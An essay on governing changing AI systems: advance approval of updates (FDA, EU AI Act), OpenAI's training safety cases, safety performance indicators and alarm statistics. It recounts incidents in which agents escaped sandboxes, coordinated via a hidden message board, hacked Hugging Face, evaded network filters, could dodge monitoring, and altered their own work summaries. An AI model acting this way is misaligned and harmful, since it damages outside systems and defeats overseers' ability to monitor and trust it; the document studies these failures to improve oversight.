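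Because a company could lose money by missing its trigger, the bond gives it a reason to set the trigger high or test less often. The authority would therefore have to judge the trigger as well as the response, which requires the technical knowledge and independence that Mengesha says existing institutions lack. He accepts that companies might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation, but he argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later. This seems right for voluntary filings and exercises, which cost little, but the bonds and rewards need more care because they change what companies have reason to report.

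### False alarms, missed signs and moved triggers

Setting a trigger early makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a developer prepares for a quantity to double every 89 days and sets its trigger at 24% of the limit, but the quantity doubles every seven months. The model would take over 14 months to get from the trigger to the limit, so safeguards that take six months to build would be ready eight months early. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. The statistics of alarms can help balance these two errors, but people still have to decide which is worse.

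Adaptive planning partly solves this problem by matching the scale of each action to the strength of the warning. At 24% of the limit, a developer might hire staff and start designing safeguards. At 55%, it might stop expanding access to the model until the safeguards work. A false alarm at the lower trigger would waste some preparation but would not delay a useful product.

Missed alarms often come from relying on a single sign. Dewar and colleagues recommend several signposts for an important assumption, because it may fail in more than one way. The regulator could watch customer reports, unexplained activity on the company's servers, and the monitor's performance on planted attacks. These signs help only if they do not all miss the same problems.

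Someone may also fake a sign. Dewar and colleagues mention an enemy sending false messages and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. Flood planners rarely have this problem, but AI companies and even their models can influence the readings. Signs that are hard to fake are more useful. For example, a company would find it much harder to fake a successful shutdown in front of outside inspectors than to describe its safeguards in a document.

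The people in charge may also move a trigger when they reach it, and this is sometimes justified. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a guide to climate adaptation, describes accepting a change and adjusting the objective as an often overlooked strategy. *Turning points in climate change adaptation* treats renegotiating objectives as a normal part of governing adaptation. A town may decide that it can tolerate occasional flooding in a car park. An AI developer may learn that a test made the danger look greater than it was, much as the Environment Agency found that it had overestimated the loss of habitat.

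Outsiders find it hard to tell such corrections from excuses, especially if the company discovers the error the week before a profitable release. It helps if the people who would benefit from a change can't approve it alone, and if the old trigger stays in force until someone else has checked the reasons. The Thames plan is also protected by holding reviews on fixed dates, even if the water hasn't reached a wall. An AI developer could do the same, but it would need far more frequent reviews. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews and would grow about a billionfold over the ten years between reviews of the Thames plan.

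## Approving changes before they are made

A full safety review of every AI update may cost more than a developer or regulator can afford. The regulator can instead approve a set of future changes in advance. The developer describes the changes it expects to make, how far each may go and what tests each new version must pass. If the regulator agrees, the developer can release any version that stays within those limits and passes the tests. Any other significant change needs a new approval.

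Suppose an inspector approves a landlord's boiler in October, knowing that the burner may fail before spring. The inspector could also approve three replacement burners then, on condition that an engineer measures the exhaust after fitting one and finds carbon monoxide below a stated level. If the burner fails in January, the landlord can replace it the same day. But the inspector won't see the new burner before the tenants use it, so the agreement is only as reliable as the exhaust test. The agreement also doesn't cover converting the boiler to hydrogen, which nobody considered in October.

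### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed guidance on approving changes to medical devices in advance. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers would otherwise have to make a new submission for each significant change to a device. That is awkward for software that developers can improve by retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

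The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the December 2024 version hardly altered the permitted changes or the required parts of a plan, but widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general. The law firm King & Spalding notes that another draft from August 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI.

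One early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In one of the supporting studies, eight nurses who were not ultrasound experts took pictures with its help, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the pictures. In its 2021 action plan on AI software, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

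The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts. The table shows what each part might contain for software like Caption Guidance, using invented examples in the last column.

| Part | What it settles | Possible entry for heart-ultrasound software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes the manufacturer may make | Retrain the software on more scans; support two named models of probe |
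| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Test on scans from 500 patients kept out of training; release only if accuracy is at least 90% for every listed patient group and no lower than the original version's |
| Impact assessment | Why the device will stay safe and effective after the changes | One new probe gives grainier pictures, so test every retrained version on both probes |

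The description has to be specific enough for the FDA to judge, so "improve performance" would be too vague. Each change must also keep the device within its intended use, so the makers of the heart software could not use the plan to make it help nurses take pictures of the liver. They would also have to state whether updates are installed automatically or manually, and whether every hospital gets the same version.

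In the protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark before it has a new version to test, so it cannot choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. A version that fails must stay off the market. The manufacturer can't release it by lowering the pass mark, since a change to the plan generally needs the FDA's agreement too.

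In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, including bias against some patients, and considers how the changes affect one another. This last task grows quickly with the number of changes. A plan with six changes, each of which can be made or left out, allows 64 possible versions of the device. Testing six versions with one change each would miss any fault that appears only when two changes are combined.

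Manufacturers can use a flowchart in the FDA's guidance to decide whether a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The FDA also wants manufacturers to publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the required performance, so that doctors know the product may change.

By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them without a change plan. The number of plans would be weak evidence that the method works. It would be more useful to know how many updates manufacturers have released under their plans, how many candidate versions failed the tests, and whether any version that passed later harmed patients.

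### The European rule on planned changes

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", as defined in the Act.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43(4), changes to the performance or other aspects of a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The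 documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

The Act gives the provider more freedom than the American rule, under which the FDA reads each plan before it authorises the device. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company can therefore write the list of permitted changes, judge it adequate and later decide that an update falls within it, although regulators may examine the file afterwards. The Act also does not expressly require a separate pass mark for each planned change.

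Nobody knows how well this will work, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An amending law has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026.

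The rule will also be of limited use for frontier AI. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and does not require a conformity assessment of the models themselves. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model does need an assessment for the tool. It could list "switch to the supplier's next model" as a planned change, but it could hardly describe how a model the supplier has not trained yet will rank job applicants.

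### Safety cases before training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes an approval step before the new version exists. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, which it calls "an aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

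The idea of a safety case for training predates the new guidelines. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers could use safety cases to justify developing a system, including training it, as well as deploying it. However, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. Models at the High level needed them only before deployment. The new guidelines apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's level.

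*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in full. A team has to argue that its safeguards are adequate in three areas: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the team checks its training data with both software and people, fixes exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For monitoring, the team has to catch known types of misbehaviour reliably. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

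The case then goes through an internal review:

1. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
2. The training team responds to the dissent.
3. Senior leaders review the case. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists them as a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

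The leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would include this in the leader's performance review. The company's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a prepared procedure for pausing every affected run.

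In FDA terms, these guidelines resemble a modification protocol without a description of modifications. The reviewers approve the data, the scoring, the monitoring and the grounds for stopping, but not a stated range of models that training may produce. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company. A training team therefore has to show only that it can make the model safely. Even so, this requirement partly addresses the complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers leave their safety arguments until the model is finished.

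Everyone with a veto works for the company. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. He worries that the guidelines rely on lists of known risks.

### What OpenAI has done since

When OpenAI published the guidelines, it had paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, three days after the guidelines appeared. Three days is very little time to write a safety case, have a colleague challenge it and answer the objections, although the company had already begun putting the guidelines into practice.

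Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Since a training team has to argue that its monitoring is adequate, a monitoring flaw like this could invalidate its safety case even if the rest were sound.

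*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required researchers to link an approved safety case to every research job in which a model acts as an agent. These jobs include evaluations and data processing as well as reinforcement learning, so the rule covers more than the training runs the September guidelines addressed.

OpenAI also brought in outside assessors. Its 16 November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are for assessments "complementing our safety cases", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. One of the four claims Apollo will test is that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions, which is the kind of claim a safety case for a training run needs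 to support.

But the assessors cannot see everything. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Safety researchers told NPR that the scheme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The assessors can publish criticism, but nothing in the published terms lets them stop a run.

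Oversight inside OpenAI is partly optional. When the company reviews a model between stages, its Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. An optional review is much weaker than a required one, particularly when a release is late and competitors are ahead.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that every developer should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They leave open who would enforce this. OpenAI has separately proposed international standards, which it said would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Under its current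 process, OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are adequate, whereas a device manufacturer has to persuade the FDA before it can sell its product.

### How small permitted changes add up

A series of changes can produce an unacceptable system even if each change is acceptable on its own. Suppose a plan permits any update to a diagnostic device as long as the share of sick patients it detects falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. The original device misses 50 of every 1,000 sick patients. After ten updates that each use the full allowance, it misses 150, even though every update complied with the plan.

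The regulator can prevent this by comparing every update with the version it originally approved, which would limit the total loss to one point. American law has a similar safeguard for competitors' products. A company using the simplified route for "substantially equivalent" devices must compare its product with the older device as the FDA reviewed it, without any changes later made under a plan. Otherwise each new product could be compared with an already altered version of the previous one.

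A fixed reference controls only the qualities someone measures. A chatbot could keep the same score on every safety test while becoming a little more flattering with each update. Faults can also spread between models if developers use one model to write training data for another or to grade its answers. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this problem. IT之家 reports that, under these guidelines, developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model contributed to, so that they can remove its influence if necessary.

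Risk grows with the number of updates, even if none builds on the last. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of being harmful and still passing its tests. If a developer updates its model every week and the chances are independent, there is about a 41% chance that at least one harmful version gets through in a year. Work on replaced systems has shown that one version's good record is only limited evidence about the next. A plan for weekly updates therefore needs stricter tests than a single approval would.

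Repeated attempts weaken the tests further. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer keeps retraining until something passes. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one bad version has passed is about 64%. The plan could limit the number of attempts or require new test data each time. AI developers face this problem when they run the same safety tests on successive checkpoints and keep the one with the best result.

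### Abilities that nobody can list

Advance approval covers only changes that someone foresaw. Suppose software warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable, and its approved plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer retrains it and discovers that the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer can leave that feature switched off and ask the regulator for a new approval. The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't switch off a new ability in this way. If training has made the model better at finding security flaws, users can discover and exploit that ability even if the developer never mentions it.

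OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. Employees saw these failures while using the model. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. If a regulator had made advance approval conditional on the original tests, the model could have passed them all and still failed in these ways.

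A plan could instead set limits on general capability, without listing each ability. Altman and Brockman favour basing such limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. This is attractive because reviewers don't need to know everything a model can do to ask whether it is easy to monitor.

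Perplexity is a poor boundary on its own, though. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

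Developers could also require a new review whenever a model's test scores are surprising. Before a training run, they would predict the new model's scores on a wide range of tests. Any score well above or below the predicted range would end the advance approval. This would catch some abilities that nobody had named as dangerous. It would still miss an ability that none of the tests measured, or one that the model concealed.

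Listing what a system is allowed to do is much easier than listing what it might be able to do. RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, could agree in advance to accept a new version of its coding agent if the physical limits on the robots stay the same, the agent has no new permissions and the reviewers still catch the required share of planted attacks. The company should not agree in advance to let the new version help write the checking tools, because they need to stay independent of it. Even the narrower agreement depends on the planted attacks being at least as hard to spot as any attack the new version could write, which may not be true if that version is more capable.

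## Detecting when a safety argument has stopped being true

A safety case can become false without anyone editing it. RobotCorp's agreement to accept new versions of its coding agent rests on the assumption that no version can write subtler attacks than the planted ones. That assumption could fail months before a robot hurt anyone. To find out in time, the company has to measure something that would change if the assumption failed, and its staff have to know which claim the measurement tests.

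### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case to include safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes each indicator as a quantity that the maker measures during the product's life, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that depends on how the quantity compares with the threshold. The indicators are meant to catch safeguards that looked adequate at the design stage but do not work in use.

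Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting of the standard, explains in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) that the comparison is either true or false. It supports the claim as long as it is true, but once it is false, the claim is false too, even if nobody has been harmed.

Suppose RobotCorp claims that its robot arms always stop within 0.2 seconds of something entering their space. Sensors time every stop, and one arm takes 0.35 seconds to stop for an empty cardboard box. No accident is logged, but the claim is false, and the claims that depend on it are no longer supported.

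Companies already measure many things about their products, and most of those measurements have no claim attached:

| Claim in the safety case | Reading that would show it false | Ordinary performance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Arms always stop within 0.2 seconds | One slower stop | Average stopping time |
| Reviewers catch at least 95% of harmful code | A catch rate for planted attacks clearly below 95% | Code changes reviewed each week |
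| The agent cannot reach the internet during tests | One successful outside connection | Average test score |
| Staff can withdraw the agent's work within an hour | One drill that takes longer | Customer satisfaction |

An ordinary performance measure can improve while a safety claim is failing. An average stopping time of 0.12 seconds looks excellent, and a single stop of 0.35 seconds barely changes it, even if that stop exceeds the limit claimed in the safety case. The same measure can also track both performance and safety. For example, review speed becomes a safety indicator if the safety case claims that reviewers spend at least ten minutes on each change.

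Practitioners disagree about what a breach means. Koopman treats the claim as false, while an industry presentation by Carlson calls it only "potentially invalid". Which view is better depends on the claim. If RobotCorp claims that something never happens, one reliable observation of it refutes the claim. If RobotCorp claims that something happens at a certain average rate, a breach may be due to chance, and engineers need statistics to judge whether it is.

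### Telling a false assumption from a bad week

Suppose a safety case assumes that an AI agent causes an average of 2 minor incidents a week, and one week the company records 7. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k incidents is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!. The chances of 0 to 6 incidents add up to 99.55%, so 7 or more would occur in 0.45% of weeks if the assumption held.

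The company checks the count every week, so the chance of a false alarm grows over the year. If nothing has changed, the chance of getting through 52 weeks without a count of 7 or more is 0.9955 to the 52nd power, or about 79%. The alarm would therefore go off falsely in about 21% of such years. With twenty indicators like this one, the company should expect about four to give a false alarm each year.

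Raising the threshold to 8 incidents lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 5.5% a year, but it also makes the alarm slower to detect a real increase. If the true rate doubled to 4 a week, the alarm would take nine weeks on average to go off with a threshold of 7, and twenty with a threshold of 8.

A sequential test does better because it adds up evidence from one week to the next. Abraham Wald developed the idea during the Second World War to save time when inspecting military supplies. The company could use a version of it like this:

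1. It decides what change it most needs to detect, such as a doubling from 2 incidents a week to 4.
2. It starts with a score of 1. Each week it multiplies the score by how many times more likely that week's count would be at a rate of 4 than at a rate of 2. For k incidents, this ratio is 2^k × e^(−2).
3. It raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

A week with 2 incidents multiplies the score by 0.54, and a week with 7 multiplies it by 17.3. Seven incidents in the first week would fall just short of triggering an alarm, but 4 more the following week would raise the score to 37.5. If the assumption is true, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, no matter how long the company keeps monitoring.

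This guarantee can delay the alarm. During ordinary weeks the score shrinks towards zero, and it has to climb back before it can raise an alarm. If the agent caused exactly 2 incidents a week for six months and then began to cause 4, the company would not find out for about another six months. One remedy is to start a new score every week, keep all the old ones running, and raise the alarm when any of them reaches 1,040 (52 times 20).

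| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more incidents in a week | 21% | 9 weeks |
| 8 or more incidents in a week | 5.5% | 20 weeks |
| One running score reaches 20 | At most 5% | 5 weeks if the rate doubles at the start, 26 weeks if it doubles after six months |
| A fresh score each week, any reaching 1,040 | At most 5% | About 10 weeks |

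All these figures assume that incidents are independent. A single software fault can cause five incidents in an afternoon, which would set off any of these alarms. The company could count separate faults instead of incidents, or use a distribution that allows for clusters. It can also read the reports before an alarm goes off. Seven incidents in one week justify an hour of an engineer's time whatever the score, and one very serious incident justifies much more.

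### Cases that last as long as the system

An alarm is useful only if someone then changes the safety case or the system, and traditional practice makes little provision for this. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes conventional safety cases as static. Engineers write one to get a design approved for service and do not expect to update it often. On this view, if experience in operation forces them to change the argument, it was invalid to begin with. That view suits an autopilot better than a model that its developer keeps retraining.

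In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a safety case that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. Their *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* illustrates the idea with an example from aviation. The engineers identify the assumptions they are least sure of, monitor data that bear on them, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and change the system or the case in response. The paper's stated aim is to be proactive, so the engineers look for weakening assumptions before an accident exposes one.

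*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a way to calculate how much a failed assumption matters. Its example is a self-taxiing aircraft. The paper links safety indicators to a model of the barriers that keep a hazard from becoming an accident, and uses the measurements to revise the estimated risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the aircraft drifts off its line once in 1,000 journeys, a monitor misses 1 drift in 100, and the crew fail to correct 1 in 10 of those missed drifts. The aircraft then leaves the taxiway once in a million journeys. If operating records show that the monitor misses 1 drift in 20, the estimated risk is five times as high, or once in 200,000 journeys, even though no aircraft has left the taxiway.

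Software can redo that calculation every night, but it cannot add a barrier or hazard that the engineers left out of the model. People still have to reread the argument when something surprises them.

Japanese researchers began from a more pessimistic view of complex systems. The DEOS project, which Mario Tokoro led from 2006, took it for granted that large connected systems never have a final specification. Their owners change their aims, suppliers replace parts, and some failures will happen whatever anyone does. The project's answer, Open Systems Dependability, is the ability to keep providing the service that people expect under these conditions while remaining accountable to them. It separates two cycles of work, both of which start from ordinary operation:

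- In the failure response cycle, staff act when the system leaves its agreed operating range or seems about to. They prevent or limit the failure, restore the service and look for the cause.
- In the change accommodation cycle, the parties agree on new requirements because the aims or surroundings have changed, and engineers then design, build and test a new version. An investigation in the failure response cycle can also start this one.

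The separation is practical because the two kinds of work run at different speeds. An operator who has to stop a misbehaving agent in ten minutes has no time to reconsider the agent's purpose first. But restarting the agent is not enough if the cause was a requirement that no longer made sense. The link between the cycles is meant to stop people from closing the matter too early.

DEOS also treats the assurance case as an agreement. Users, operators, developers and regulators negotiate what it should claim, and a database records each agreement and the reasons for it. When an assumption fails, people can look up who accepted it and why. The organisation must then explain to those affected what went wrong and what it will change. IEC 62853, an international standard from 2018, is built around the same four activities: consensus building, accountability, failure response and change accommodation.

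The standard covers how an organisation should work, so following it does not guarantee that the claims are true. For example, every party could agree on a false assumption and record it correctly.

### Causal models of the system and its surroundings

The alarm in the example shows that the count is too high but gives no reason. Suppose the agent carries out 100,000 tasks a week, causes an incident in 1 task out of 10,000, and the company notices 20% of the incidents. It will record 2 a week. Any of three changes could raise that to 7:

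- Customers give the agent 350,000 tasks a week. The company needs more investigators.
- The agent fails 3.5 times as often. The company may have to withdraw it.
- A better monitor notices 70% of incidents. The agent is no more dangerous than before, but the safety case was wrong from the start, because there were always 10 incidents a week.

Engineers can write down such relationships in a structural causal model, which consists of a list of variables, an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a rule for how each effect depends on its causes. They can then work out what would happen if they changed one cause and left the others alone. They can also use the model to see what to measure next, which in the example is the number of tasks and the share of planted incidents that the monitor catches.

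*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, examines why safety arguments about autonomous AI remain uncertain and proposes extensions to conventional methods. Its framework uses causal models, which *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes in more detail. These models cover conditions in the system, its environment and its context, and define the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. Engineers can use them to trace a hazard to its causes, pass safety requirements down to components, and adjust a constraint when the context changes.

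The diagram makes it easier than a list of indicators does to see which claims a change affects. If RobotCorp replaces its monitor, engineers can follow the arrows from the monitor to find every claim that relies on the incident count. With a list, they might check only the claims that mention the monitor.

The approach is still a proposal. Burton and colleagues say only that their extensions, if combined, "may go some way" to closing the gaps. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method, and their illustration shows that engineers can build such a model, but not that it helps. To test that, researchers could compare how soon teams with and without a model notice a broken assumption.

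The main danger is that the causal diagram is missing arrows. The method works best where engineers understand the causes, as they do for sensors and brakes. For a frontier model, nobody could yet draw many of the important arrows, because they represent causes inside the network. A University of York article examines whether a model of the world can represent the assumptions, uncertainties and limits on which safety claims depend.

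### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face came from a false assumption about a test environment. The company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products, because it believed the sandboxes kept agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. Although OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox involved, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both beliefs had been false since May.

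| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for others during training | |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet | An internal team observes unauthorised messages and internet access in late May |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4 July | Agent activity puts a shared internal service out of action | OpenAI opens a security incident the next day, repairs the service and resumes the evaluations |
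| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face discloses the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Another alert reports unusual use of credentials | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluations and investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face | It notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role the next day |

The entry for 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board. Yet the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant. According to OpenAI's presentation at a security conference, cited in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials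 and heard that they had already been revoked.

A simple indicator, the number of successful internet connections, could have shown the problem much earlier. The claim was that agents in these sandboxes could not reach the internet, so the threshold was zero. An agent crossed it on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began, and detecting this did not require knowing how the agent had connected. A similar count of messages between agents that were meant to work alone could have shown the first breach two weeks before that.

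OpenAI had evidence of both breaches but no rule connecting that evidence to a decision. The staff on call in June considered whether the evaluation had to stop. Their decision would have been easier if a safety case had made the weaker safeguards conditional on the claim of isolation, because the breach alone would have removed the grounds for running the evaluation with those safeguards. This is a judgement in hindsight, and a busy team might have overruled the indicator too. But it would have had to do so openly and explain why a false claim did not matter.

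Monitoring coverage would have been another useful indicator. OpenAI was using software to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI used the incident to improve how well its monitoring recognises this behaviour. Evidence from the public product was also of little help, because the evaluations did not use the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. In a later test, these could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

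A third sign suggested a problem but did not refute any claim in the safety case. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company could have tracked how much effort agents spent on apparently impossible tasks. This would ordinarily be a performance measure, but it becomes a safety indicator if the safety case includes a claim that agents stop when they cannot make progress.

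OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It let individual jobs resume after assessing them. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Another reason for these measures was that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyber capability.

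OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a serious concern, and expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June, the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it. The new rule is closer to a safety case, which starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

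The new arrangements soon failed at a different point. On 20 September a model in training got around network filters to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop did not work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Regular drills would provide an indicator for the claim that the automatic stop works.

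OpenAI now tests containment continuously by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The test results are close to a safety performance indicator, provided that a single breach suspends the work that depends on the sandbox. OpenAI also says it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Agents that can break into a company's systems may also be able to change its measurements. During the July incident, agents could read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter. This protects an indicator's history, but only for activity that someone recorded.

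Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the agents' behaviour during the attack, but not the signs that staff missed in May and June or the alert that led to the discovery. The evidence on why detection took so long therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

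### Harms that are slow, unreported or hard to trace

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but other victims may not notice theirs. OpenAI's agents also breached a Medicare statistics portal run by an Australian government agency, and the company took 84 days to tell the agency. A safety indicator that relied on reports from victims could have shown nothing in that time. *Profitable Panic*, a commentary, describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about a murder to a police website during tests in July. A spam filter caught the tip, and Anthropic did not discover the incident until 28 September. Nobody was harmed, but any claim that the tests could not affect outsiders had been false for two months.

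Published incidents are a poor basis for estimating rates. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company has since introduced a reporting framework under which any employee can flag a case, though technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI also warns that the six cases do not show how often its models misbehave. *Profitable Panic* complains that nobody reports how often AI systems work without trouble. The complaint is fair, because nobody can calculate a rate from the reports without knowing the number of uses.

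Comparing incident reports from two independent sources can help estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents, customers report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Customers reported 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%, so if they are equally likely to report any incident, their 30 reports imply about 100 incidents in total. The company knows of 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to catch the same obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones. An agent that hides its mistakes would cause this problem, and ITPro describes a model that altered its own work summaries in 27 known instances.

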